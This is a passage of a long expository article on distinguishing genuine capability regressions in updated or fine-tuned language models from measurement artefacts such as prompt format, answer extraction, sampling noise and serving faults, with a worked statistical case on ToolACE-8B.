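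The other release is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which took first place on the same benchmark with 19.3%. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, relied on classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests, to stop some of the tasks. Kan and colleagues found that the new version's classifiers were weaker, but the model itself refused tasks that the classifiers used to block. The task fails for a customer either way, but a researcher testing the two models without their classifiers would see the new one refuse more and might report a regression.

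Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment because safety measures sometimes intervene in those fields. They consider both rankings defensible, since the first measures how useful a model is and the second comes closer to measuring what it can do. The second ranking also gives partial credit for legal and financial tasks, so differences between the two are not always due to refusals.

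### Why the cause usually stays unknown

If both versions of a model are still available, one tester can run them under the same conditions and establish that a score changed. Establishing the cause requires a third model, trained like the new version but without the suspected part of the training, and the public almost never gets one. DeepSeek could explain R1's low score on Chinese facts because it knew how the model behaved without the safety training. Nobody outside OpenAI could test a version of GPT-4's June 2023 update trained without the function-calling examples.

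Companies also change many things in one release. Opus 4.7 came with a different way of allocating reasoning, higher image resolution and newer training data. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* launch page also lists better use of notes kept in files, and Natural 20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* describes the release as a large-scale trial of safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Settings can matter as much as training. When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its programming tool Claude Code, users reported that the tool felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the change in April 2026.

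The choice of tests introduces another difficulty, and it can exaggerate losses as well as hide them. Suppose a company compares two equally good versions on twenty benchmarks, and chance alone has a 2.5% probability of producing a notable drop on each. The probability of at least one such drop is

$$1-0.975^{20}\approx 0.40$$

Anyone who looks for a regression in a long table of results will often find one, but a company can also leave a weak result out. Google promised better function calling without including a test of it, and DeepSeek said R1 was weak at function calling without giving a score.

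Leaderboard scores are also subject to a selection effect, because developers screen models before release. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it looks at a large number of metrics to decide whether to release a model. Developers presumably withhold versions with severe losses or train them further, so the public mostly sees milder cases. Small regressions in released models are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning does little damage.

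## Faults of measurement that look like regressions

A new version of a model can score lower than the old one without being less capable. The cause may be the questions, the marking, chance or the servers that run the model. The best-known case is the claim that GPT-4 had lost the ability to recognise prime numbers.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared GPT-4's March snapshot with its June snapshot, which introduced function calling. They asked each snapshot whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American reported the result to a general audience in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

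Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a model that cannot recognise primes scores 100% if it always answers "yes" and zero if it always answers "no". They ran both snapshots on 500 composite numbers, and the March version almost always guessed "prime" while the June version almost always guessed "composite". Even when the March version seemed to reason, it usually listed the possible factors and then answered without testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's usual guess had changed but its ability had not.

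Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test. Their revised results give these percentages of correct answers:

| GPT-4 snapshot | Primes | Composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6 | 70.4 | 84.0 |
| June 2023 | 2.4 | 99.8 | 51.1 |

A model that always answered "composite" would score 50%, so the June version's 51.1% shows almost no ability to tell primes from composites. The March version's 70.4% on composites may differ from what Narayanan and Kapoor saw because the two teams tested different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version probably recognized that even numbers aren't prime and guessed at the harder ones.

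The revised paper also contains evidence of a real change. The March version's replies averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged four, because it mostly ignored the instruction to think step by step. Without that instruction, the two versions scored 59.6% and 51.0%, so the gap shrank from 33 points to 9. On a second task, counting "happy numbers" (numbers that reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of their squared digits), the score from March to June fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the instruction but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without it. GPT-4 had become worse at reasoning on request, which is a regression for anyone who relied on that prompt, even if a different prompt could have restored the reasoning.

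Chen and colleagues also gave the models 50 easy programming problems and sent each reply straight to an online judge. The share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its programs, which made the replies invalid Python. As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, the first version of the paper did not check whether the programs inside the marks were correct. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the June version scored 70% and the March version still scored 52%, so the apparent loss of programming skill was an artefact. But the prompt had asked for code only, so the June version did follow instructions less well, and an application that ran its replies directly would have broken.

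Format can create a false gain in the same way. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 inside LangChain, a software framework, to answer questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. The score rose from 1.2% with the March version to 37.8% with a later version. In one example, the March version had produced the right answer, but LangChain could not parse its reply and returned an error.

### Answer extraction and test settings

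In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) held the model and the questions fixed and changed one part of a test at a time. The table gives the lowest and highest scores, in percent.

| What changed | Model and test | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for finding the answer in a reply | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 54.6 | 90.4 |
| Limit on a reply's length (256 or 1,024 tokens) | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 51.6 | 93.2 |
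| Scoring method and prompt layout | Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 21.1 | 77.2 |
| Order of the same five worked examples | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 35.8 | 69.8 |

For the first row, Verma generated the replies once and marked them with three different rules. The most lenient rule gave the lowest score because it sometimes took a number from the middle of the working as the final answer. A more lenient rule therefore doesn't guarantee a fairer score.

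The output length limit matters most for models that have learned to reason before they answer. With a limit of 256 tokens, the harness cut off 59% of Qwen3-8B's ordinary replies. With reasoning mode on, the model used all its tokens for reasoning and scored 8.4%. Comparing a parent model that answers briefly with a fine-tuned model that reasons at length is unfair if the limit only suits the parent.

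The below-chance MMLU score of 21.1% came from likelihood scoring. The harness looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply, but the prompt used a chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), and the letter did not reliably come first. Three other ways of running the test agreed to within two points. The same mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so no standard correction can fix it.

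Changing how answers are extracted from replies can also reorder models. *AuditKIT* (2026) describes a test in which three models labelled 100 sentences as positive or negative. Llama-2-13b-chat scored 58%, the lowest of the three. When the software searched the same replies for the label, its score rose to 91% and the differences between the models were no longer statistically significant.

Fine-tuning can make a model more sensitive to such settings. *Augur* (2026), which presents a system for predicting how people will react to product and policy changes, compares three models on 11 cases with known answers. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B got none right under a generic prompt, the worst result of the three, and eight right (73%) under the prompt it was trained to expect, the best result. Under the generic prompt, the models recommended actions outside the five the test allowed. A researcher who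 used only that prompt would have reported that fine-tuning severely damaged the model. Eleven cases is a very small sample, but a change from none to eight is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Whether JSON output harms reasoning

Function-calling models write JSON, and many benchmarks ask for it. If that request itself makes a model reason worse, a comparison between a parent tested in prose and a successor tested in JSON will show a false regression. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported large losses from JSON and similar formats. Their GSM8K results, averaged over several wordings of the prompt, include these percentages:

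| Model | Free text | JSON, any fields | JSON with prescribed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

A plain request for JSON hardly affected three of the four models. Scores fell most when the prompt also specified the fields. Formatting errors probably caused Claude's drop, since 60% of its JSON replies on GSM8K failed to parse. They don't explain GPT-3.5's drop, because nearly all of its replies parsed. The order of the fields may be part of the explanation. On Last Letter, a task in which the model joins the last letters of four names, every GPT-3.5 reply in OpenAI's JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model had to answer before it had done any reasoning.

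The effect also depended on the task. In classification, where the model picks from a fixed set of labels, JSON mode often matched or beat free text.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the conclusion on behalf of .txt, which develops software for constrained decoding, a method that blocks any token that would break the required format. Kurt found that the prose and JSON prompts were not equivalent. One JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, describing the fields or mentioning JSON. Tam and colleagues had also used a second language model to find the answers in the replies. Kurt rescored one set of their saved Last Letter replies and got 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with their language model and 61% with patterns he had adjusted to fit those replies.

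With better prompts, Llama-3-8B scored 78% on GSM8K with constrained decoding and 77% without it. On Last Letter, it scored 77% with constrained decoding and 73% without it. These results are good evidence that the original losses were avoidable, but weak evidence that constrained decoding improves scores, because the lead on Last Letter is only six questions out of 150. Both Last Letter runs also asked for JSON and only one enforced it, so that comparison measures only the effect of enforcing the format.

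Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the effect of requesting an output format separately from the effect of enforcing it. In six open models, requesting a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss. In three recent commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano), the request caused almost no loss, and average accuracy rose slightly.

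Requiring a structured output format lowers scores more for older and smaller models. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that JSON lowered GPT-4o's score on hard mathematics problems by 12.2 points and a Claude Haiku model's by 36.2. XML, whose syntax is quite different, lowered their scores by 13.2 and 30.0 points. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters may produce valid JSON that contains a wrong answer.

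Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, agree that the prompt causes most of the loss but find that enforcement helps. They give a proof for the case in which the reasoning is already fixed and the correct answer $Y^*$ fits the required format. Blocking invalid tokens changes its probability from $P(Y^*)$ to

$$\frac{P(Y^*)}{Z}$$

where $Z$, the product of the probabilities of all the permitted tokens at each step, is never more than 1. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 40%, and blocking removes invalid tokens worth 20% at a single step, $Z$ is 0.8 and the probability rises to 50%. The proof doesn't cover a model that has to reason inside the JSON, because the constraint may then change the reasoning too.

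The two teams also mark answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if the software can't extract it, so enforcement raises scores when it makes replies readable to the software. Lee and colleagues search unreadable replies for the answer, and use a language model to judge mathematics answers. This difference probably explains part of their disagreement over enforcement. Both sets of results support the conclusion that two models being compared need the same prompt and the same required format.

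### Prompted and native function calling

BFCL can test a model in two modes. In native mode, the harness passes the function descriptions through the developer's own function-calling interface. In prompted mode, it puts them in an ordinary prompt and asks for calls as text. In the GitHub discussion *Why Does Function Calling Lower Model Accuracy on Berkeley Leaderboard?*, a user noticed that GPT-4-1106-Preview scored 85.65 in prompted mode but only 79.65 in native mode, so the native interface seemed to make the model worse at function calling.

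The reply pointed to the breakdown by category. Some native interfaces could not produce several calls at once, a restriction that prompting doesn't have, so a model using one might do well on simple tasks and score zero on parallel ones. This explains how a gap can arise in general, but it doesn't establish what happened to this snapshot. The GPT-3.5 version with the same 1106 label could already produce several calls at once.

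The order of the two modes had reversed by the end of 2024, when GPT-4o-2024-08-06 ranked second in native mode and third when prompted on the third version of BFCL. A difference between interfaces could therefore look like a change in skill if an old model were tested in one mode and a new model in the other. On the early leaderboard, that difference was six points.

The syntax required for calls also affects scores. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) tested two models that fill in tokens in a flexible order instead of strictly from left to right. On BFCL's live tasks, Dream-7B scored 63.9% when it had to write calls in JSON and 22.4% in Python, while LLaDA-8B scored 59.6% in JSON and 50.3% in Python. Gorilla, the Berkeley group behind BFCL, added a measure of format sensitivity in July 2025.

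### Chance

If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the questions it might have contained. The standard error then measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another. For a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is 3.9 points. For the difference between two models with similar scores, it is about 1.4 times as large, or 5.5 points, and a gap must be nearly twice that, about 11 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. By this measure, the six-point drop in Llama-3's HumanEval score after LoRA training on API-Bank could be due to chance.

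The formula assumes that questions are independent, but in some benchmarks they aren't. DROP asks many questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage may get several answers wrong. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 for DROP with the formula and 1.34 after accounting for questions that share a passage. For MGSM, which repeats each problem in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

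Small tests need a different method. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars are much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model solves all 30 problems in a mathematics competition, $p$ is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail a problem of that kind.

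Part of the variation comes from the randomness in a model's own answers. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the same 150 GSM8K problems with identical settings. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 10 differed by at least three points, so a test that counts a three-point drop as a regression would often flag an unchanged model. The ten scores have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, while the binomial formula gives a standard error of 3.0 points. The formula's figure is larger because it also includes variation from the choice of questions, which was the same in every run.

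Averaging several answers to each question reduces this kind of noise. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each question $K$ times multiplies the variance of the score by

$$\frac{1+2/K}{3}$$

Averaging four answers per question halves the variance, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that when both models answer the same questions, random variation in the answers usually matters more than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, averaging answers and comparing the models question by question together reduce the smallest detectable gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

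Randomness can be reduced by setting the temperature to zero, which limits how freely a model chooses its words. Arnob's scores then varied by only 0.67 points, though one problem still got different answers in different runs. Miller advises against doing this because it changes what is being tested. In one of his examples, a model with an expected score of 67% at normal temperature scores 75% at zero. A developer who compares two versions at temperature zero learns little about how they compare at the setting customers use.

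### Serving faults and test machines

A model's output can get worse even if its weights stay the same. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had declined. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarises the three faults the company found: some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer output more often than it should have. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that it is difficult to run the service on three hardware platforms.

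The faults overlapped and affected different models. According to status notes that Willison quotes, one affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had problems for 56.5 hours. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, though not all of them necessarily got a worse reply. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

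Users experienced these losses, but training did not cause them. Anyone who tested Sonnet 4 in July and again in late August might have concluded that Anthropic had changed the model. A change in default settings, like the one Anthropic made to Claude Code in 2026, can mislead a tester in the same way.

Many companies host copies of the same open model, and its score can also depend on the inference engine, the program each host uses to run it. Verma cites a 2026 survey in which one reasoning model's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points across five engines, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. Some of the gap came from default settings that a tester could correct, and some from small numerical differences that accumulate as the model generates text.

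A host may also serve a compressed copy to save memory. Verma compared Qwen3-14B with a 4-bit version, which scored 0.7 points lower on MMLU, 0.6 higher on GSM8K and 3.0 lower on HumanEval. The HumanEval difference is only five programs, and a compressed Mistral-7B showed no such loss, so a tester can't correct for compression by subtracting a fixed amount. Customers may not know which copy they are using. Arnob cites an August 2026 study of 16 providers and hosts, none of which published enough information for an outsider to verify which model it was serving.

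An agent's score also depends on the machine that runs the test. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. On its second version, Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a six-point gap between the most and least generous allowances of computing resources. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, later reported faults in 28 of that version's 89 tasks. Correcting them raised agents' scores by as much as 12 points but hardly changed their ranking. An old model tested on the corrected tasks could therefore appear to beat a better successor tested on the originals.

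### Artefacts that hide a loss

Tests can also miss real damage, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others in an average score. Chen and colleagues gave 340 questions from the American medical licensing exam to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy fell by about 4.5 points, but 12.2% of the answers changed, so anywhere from about 4.5% to 8% of the questions could have gone from right to wrong. Some answers would have changed even without an update. When the team asked GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of them and the June version to 7.0%.

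Easy tests hide losses because a strong model can lose some ability and still pass nearly every task. The Arena's rating formula can illustrate this if we treat the test as the opposing model. A loss of 100 rating points would take a model from 50% to 36% on a test that matches its level, but only from 98% to 96.5% on an easy one. On HumanEval, the second drop would mean two or three more failed programs. Terminal-Bench removed saturated tasks from its fourth version.

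Likelihood marking can hide a change in behaviour because it compares the probabilities a model assigns to set answers, without having the model write a reply. If a fine-tuned model answers every geography question with a function call, its knowledge is of no use to users, but the score won't reflect this. Lenient extraction can also hide changes. Stripping the formatting marks from GPT-4's code was the right way to measure its programming ability, but it would have hidden the formatting change that broke people's software.

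A developer's own tests can miss a fault that customers notice. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems of August 2025, partly because, in the company's words, "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A benchmark that scores only the final result gives full credit for such a recovery, even though the user had to wait through the mistake.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can distort a comparison in either direction. Narayanan and Kapoor listed it in an October 2023 talk as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models, along with sensitivity to prompts and doubts about whether a test measures what it should. Suppose an old model has memorised the answers to 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions and can solve 60% of the rest. It scores 68%. A new model that has never seen the test and solves 63% of the questions scores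 five points lower, even though it is better at the task. If the new model is the contaminated one, its memorised answers can hide a real loss of ability.

Fine-tuning might also lower a score by erasing test answers that the parent model had memorised, while leaving the underlying skill intact. Users would not notice the loss. Outsiders can seldom check for this directly, but they can test models on new questions. Chen and colleagues chose the 50 newest easy problems on a programming site. Nguyen and colleagues used a 2026 mathematics competition and made a longer version of Last Letter, with eight names, after all their models had come out. If the gap between two versions of a model disappears on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, memorised answers are a likely cause.

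## How to tell a real regression from an artefact, worked on ToolACE-8B

Two papers disagree about how much general ability ToolACE-8B, a function-calling model, lost in fine-tuning. In *ToolACE*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reported negligible losses on some benchmarks. Wang and colleagues later ran the released model as a baseline for LoKI, their method of training only selected rows of weights, and measured an average fall of 16.11% on six general benchmarks. The eight steps below narrow the disagreement considerably, but neither paper includes the check that would settle it.

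### The two accounts

Liu and colleagues had language models write conversations around a pool of 26,507 functions, with one model playing the user, one the assistant and one the tools. Some conversations needed one call, others several, and others none. In a side experiment with 25,000 examples, a model trained without this mix of conversation types correctly withheld a call in 7.0% of BFCL's irrelevance tasks, compared with 86.4% for a model trained with it. The team trained ToolACE-8B itself with LoRA at rank 16, in three passes through the data.

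They then compared ToolACE-8B with its parent on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. They found "negligible performance degradation on some benchmarks" and concluded that the training had not compromised general abilities. That conclusion is broader than the finding, because the losses on the other benchmarks could have been larger. In slides for the ICLR 2025 conference, Liu and colleagues omitted "some" and reported negligible degradation on general benchmarks.

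Wang and colleagues got these scores, in percent. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ToolACE-8B | Fall in points | Fall relative to parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65.77 | 64.63 | 1.14 | 1.7% |
| GSM8K | 84.46 | 79.53 | 4.93 | 5.8% |
| HellaSwag | 73.85 | 46.81 | 27.04 | 36.6% |
| WinoGrande | 62.98 | 42.78 | 20.20 | 32.1% |
| HumanEval | 68.29 | 60.37 | 7.92 | 11.6% |
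| IFEval | 79.76 | 72.76 | 7.00 | 8.8% |
| Average | | | 11.37 | 16.1% |

The published 16.11% is the mean of the relative falls. In percentage points the average fall is 11.4.

### Step 1: Compare like with like

A fair comparison uses the same questions, prompts, evaluation harness and marking for both models. Wang and colleagues met this standard within their own experiment. They ran the parent model and ToolACE-8B through the same harness, OpenCompass, which extracted the answers from generated text on all six tests.

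The two papers are much harder to compare. They share only GSM8K and HumanEval, so Wang and colleagues' results on the other four tests don't contradict anything Liu and colleagues measured. Liu and colleagues also don't name a harness for their general tests, either in their discussion of general abilities or in the appendix on experimental details. They may have scored the multiple-choice tests by likelihood, which would have hidden any problems with the format of the model's replies.

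Both teams tested ToolACE-8B on the third version of BFCL, so their scores can show how closely their conditions matched. The overall scores are close, at 59.2% for Liu and colleagues and 58.3% for Wang and colleagues, but the multi-turn scores were 14.4% and 7.6%, and the irrelevance scores were 83.8% and 88.1%. The benchmark's software may have changed between the two tests, or the released weights may differ from the ones Liu and colleagues tested. Because the papers differ this much on a shared test, a gap of a few points between their GSM8K scores would not prove either of them wrong.

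### Step 2: Check the scores against chance

Guessing on WinoGrande scores about 50%, but ToolACE-8B scored 42.78%. On the usual 1,267 items, guessing has a standard error of 1.4 points, so this score is about five standard errors below chance. Either the model chose the wrong option more often than the right one, or some of its replies contained no answer that OpenCompass could extract.

Two other results in the LoKI paper make unreadable replies the likelier explanation. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 44.20% on WinoGrande before any further training, so even an untouched model can score below chance in this set-up. A version of that model trained to grade search results from 1 to 7 scored 0.00% on both WinoGrande and HellaSwag. Forgetting can't produce a zero on a two-option test like WinoGrande, so presumably the model went on replying with grades.

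Suppose that ToolACE-8B kept all of its parent's ability but gave unreadable replies to a share $u$ of the questions, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. Its score would be the parent's multiplied by $1-u$, so

$$u=1-\frac{\text{ToolACE-8B's score}}{\text{parent's score}}$$

This gives 0.32 for WinoGrande and 0.37 for HellaSwag. If about a third of the replies were unreadable, that would explain both falls without any loss of common sense. The calculation can't confirm that this happened, because neither paper reports how many replies were unreadable.

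The WinoGrande score also fits a complete loss of the ability. If the model guessed whenever it gave a readable answer, it would need unreadable replies in only $1-42.78/50$, or 14%, of cases to get this score. A score below chance is good evidence that something went wrong with the answers, but it doesn't show that the ability survived. HellaSwag has four options, so its 46.81% is well above chance and could reflect a real loss with no unreadable replies.

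The LoKI models, which trained on the same collection of function calls, stayed within about three points of the parent on both tests, so training on this data evidently doesn't have to ruin either score. But Liu and colleagues released only a subset of their data, so the LoKI models probably trained on less of it than ToolACE-8B did, which weakens the comparison.

### Step 3: See which tests make up the average

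The six relative falls add up to 96.6 percentage points, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande account for 68.7 of those, or 71%. Without these two benchmarks, the average relative fall is 7.0%, and the average absolute fall drops from 11.4 points to 5.2.

Removing inconvenient tests after seeing the results makes it easy to reach a favoured conclusion, so there should be a reason to remove a test other than the size of its fall. WinoGrande can be removed because its score is below chance. The case for removing HellaSwag is weaker because it rests on the two tests' similar falls and shared marking method. With only WinoGrande removed, the average is 12.9%.

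### Step 4: Compare each fall with the noise

For two models that each answer $n$ questions, with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ correct, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

if the two scores are independent. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, of which the parent solved 1,114 and ToolACE-8B 1,049. The standard error is 1.49 points, so the fall of 4.93 points is about 3.3 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. On HumanEval the count went from 112 programs to 99. That fall looks larger, at 7.92 points, but with 164 problems the standard error is 5.27 points and the fall is only 1.5 standard errors.

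The formula fits IFEval less well, because Wang and colleagues averaged four versions of the score (strict and loose marking, each counted by prompt and by instruction). If we treat that average as a simple share of 541 prompts, the fall is about 2.7 standard errors. TriviaQA would need roughly 14,000 questions for a fall of 1.14 points to reach two standard errors.

The drop in the HellaSwag score is about 41 standard errors on the usual 10,042 items. This rules out only an unlucky choice of questions, because a harness that parses a third of the replies incorrectly will also produce a highly significant drop every time.

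### Step 5: Compare the models question by question

The formula in step 4 treats the scores as independent, but both models answer the same questions and mostly get the same ones right. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for such cases. It ignores every question on which the two models agree and uses two counts: $b$, the questions that only the old model got right, and $c$, the questions that only the new one got right. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, and $b$ follows a binomial distribution with $b+c$ tosses. McNemar's original version approximates this with the statistic

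$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

which exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time by chance.

In the industrial-tools study, Shemla and colleagues counted 21 questions that Gemma lost and 4 that it gained. McNemar's statistic for those counts is $17^2/25=11.56$, and the exact version of the test gives a probability of about 0.0009. If they had published only the totals, 84% and 67%, the formula in step 4 would have given a difference of 2.9 standard errors and a probability of about 0.004. Pairing gets more information from the same hundred questions, but it requires the researchers to keep the result for each one.

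The advantage of pairing grows when two models are nearly alike. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applied an exact form of McNemar's test to compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the parent of ToolACE-8B, on 25,282 questions. One change, which stored part of the model's working memory at lower precision, cut accuracy by 0.79 points. If the two models' scores were treated as independent, the standard error would be about 0.44 points, and the fall would pass as noise. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, and the probability of so large a fall by chance was about 0.00002. This probability comes from a one-sided test, which tests only for falls and so halves the probability. That is fair if the tester decided beforehand to ignore gains.

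They also show why counting changed answers isn't enough, since the total score depends on the balance between losses and gains. When they reran the unmodified model, or moved it to another inference engine or another type of processor, 1.3% to 2.8% of its marks changed, with no significant fall in accuracy. Another compressed version changed 8.7% of the marks and scored slightly higher than the original.

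Wang and colleagues report only totals for ToolACE-8B, so nobody can run McNemar's test from their paper. ToolACE-8B solved 65 fewer GSM8K problems than its parent, a drop of 3.3 standard errors without pairing. A paired test would give weaker evidence only if ToolACE-8B had solved more than about 160 of the 205 problems its parent failed, while failing over 220 that its parent solved. That is hard to imagine, so the paired result would almost certainly be stronger.

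ToolACE-8B's net loss of 13 problems on HumanEval may or may not be statistically significant, depending on how many problems it newly solved. If it solved 5 that its parent had failed, and failed 18 that its parent had solved, the two-sided probability would be about 0.011. With the same net loss, the probability would stay below the usual 5% threshold for up to 12 newly solved problems and rise above it at 13.

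Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine several benchmarks. One pools all the questions, which works well when a fault affects every test, but here HellaSwag's thousands of doubtful answers would swamp the rest. Another asks whether the worst single fall is too large to be the unluckiest of several, and it would pick out HellaSwag too. Fisher's method combines the probabilities $p_i$ from $T$ separate tests into

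$$-2\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_i$$

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with $2T$ degrees of freedom. The falls on GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval have one-sided probabilities of roughly 0.0005, 0.067 and 0.003. Together they give a statistic of 32 and a probability of about 0.00002. Even with both doubtful tests set aside, then, the drop in ToolACE-8B's scores is very unlikely to be chance.

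### Negative flips in ordinary updates

Software engineers run regression tests to check that a new version of a program still does what the old one did. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied this idea to language models. They measured regression by "negative flips", the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and found them across text-classification tasks. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found negative flips in updates of larger models, such as from Llama 1 to Llama 2, and saw more of them when the overall improvement was small.

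Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted them in more recent releases with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They define the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that become wrong:

$$\text{NFR}=P(\text{new model wrong}\mid\text{old model right})$$

The denominator differs from the one Harmon and colleagues used for forgetting, which was all the questions, so the two figures aren't interchangeable.

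| Update | Test | Change in score (points) | Old correct answers | Negative flips | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | GSM8K | +4.8 | 1,047 | 85 | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 951 | 277 | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | GSM8K | +35.6 | 657 | 32 | 4.9% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 449 | 248 | 55.2% |

The MMLU-Pro result for Llama shows the limits of McNemar's test. Of the 3,000 questions, the new version missed 277 that the old version had answered correctly, and it must have gained about 259, so the total score barely changed. The p-value is about 0.4, which gives no reason to think the new version is worse overall. A customer whose application depended on some of those 277 answers would still have a problem. Not all 277 represent lost knowledge, because the models answered without reasoning first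 and many of the old correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

The pattern in *MUSCLE* holds only loosely in these newer models. On MMLU-Pro, the flip rate was lowest for the update with the largest gain, but on GSM8K it had no clear relation to the gain.

Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would flip, so that an operator could send risky requests back to the old model. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions, while measures of how far the two versions differed helped more often with code and harder mathematics. In three trials they sent the riskiest tenth of requests to the old model, and accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points. Even the one clear gain is provisional, because they chose the signals after seeing the results. For now, a user who needs particular answers to stay correct is better off keeping a private set of those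 questions and testing each new version on them.

### Step 6: Read the replies and mark them again

Reading a small sample of replies is the most useful step for ToolACE-8B. On WinoGrande, OpenCompass marked about 725 of the model's 1,267 answers as wrong. If the model had kept its parent's ability, about 56% of those 725 replies would contain no readable answer, or 28 in a random sample of 50. If it had lost that ability and were guessing, about 13 in 50 would contain none. One person could read the sample and tell the two cases apart in under an hour.

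ToolACE-8B learned from its training data to write calls inside square brackets and to explain when no available function fits a request or a required detail is missing, so those are the habits to look for in its replies. It might, for example, answer a WinoGrande question by saying that it has no suitable function, and OpenCompass would find no option in that reply.

The next step is to mark both models' saved replies again with a more lenient rule and check a sample of the new marks by hand, because a lenient rule can pick up the wrong part of a reply, as it did in Verma's GSM8K experiment. The parent's replies need the same check. When Kübler and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B, the unmodified model scored close to zero on hard mathematics because of a parsing mismatch, and they dropped the test. If the parent already scores near zero, a real regression would not show.

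After that, the tester should run both models with a different prompt, such as one with worked examples that end in a bare letter, and then score the options by likelihood. For ToolACE-8B, three outcomes would mean different things:

- The HellaSwag and WinoGrande scores recover under an ordinary alternative prompt. The falls are then mostly an artefact of the original prompt and marking.
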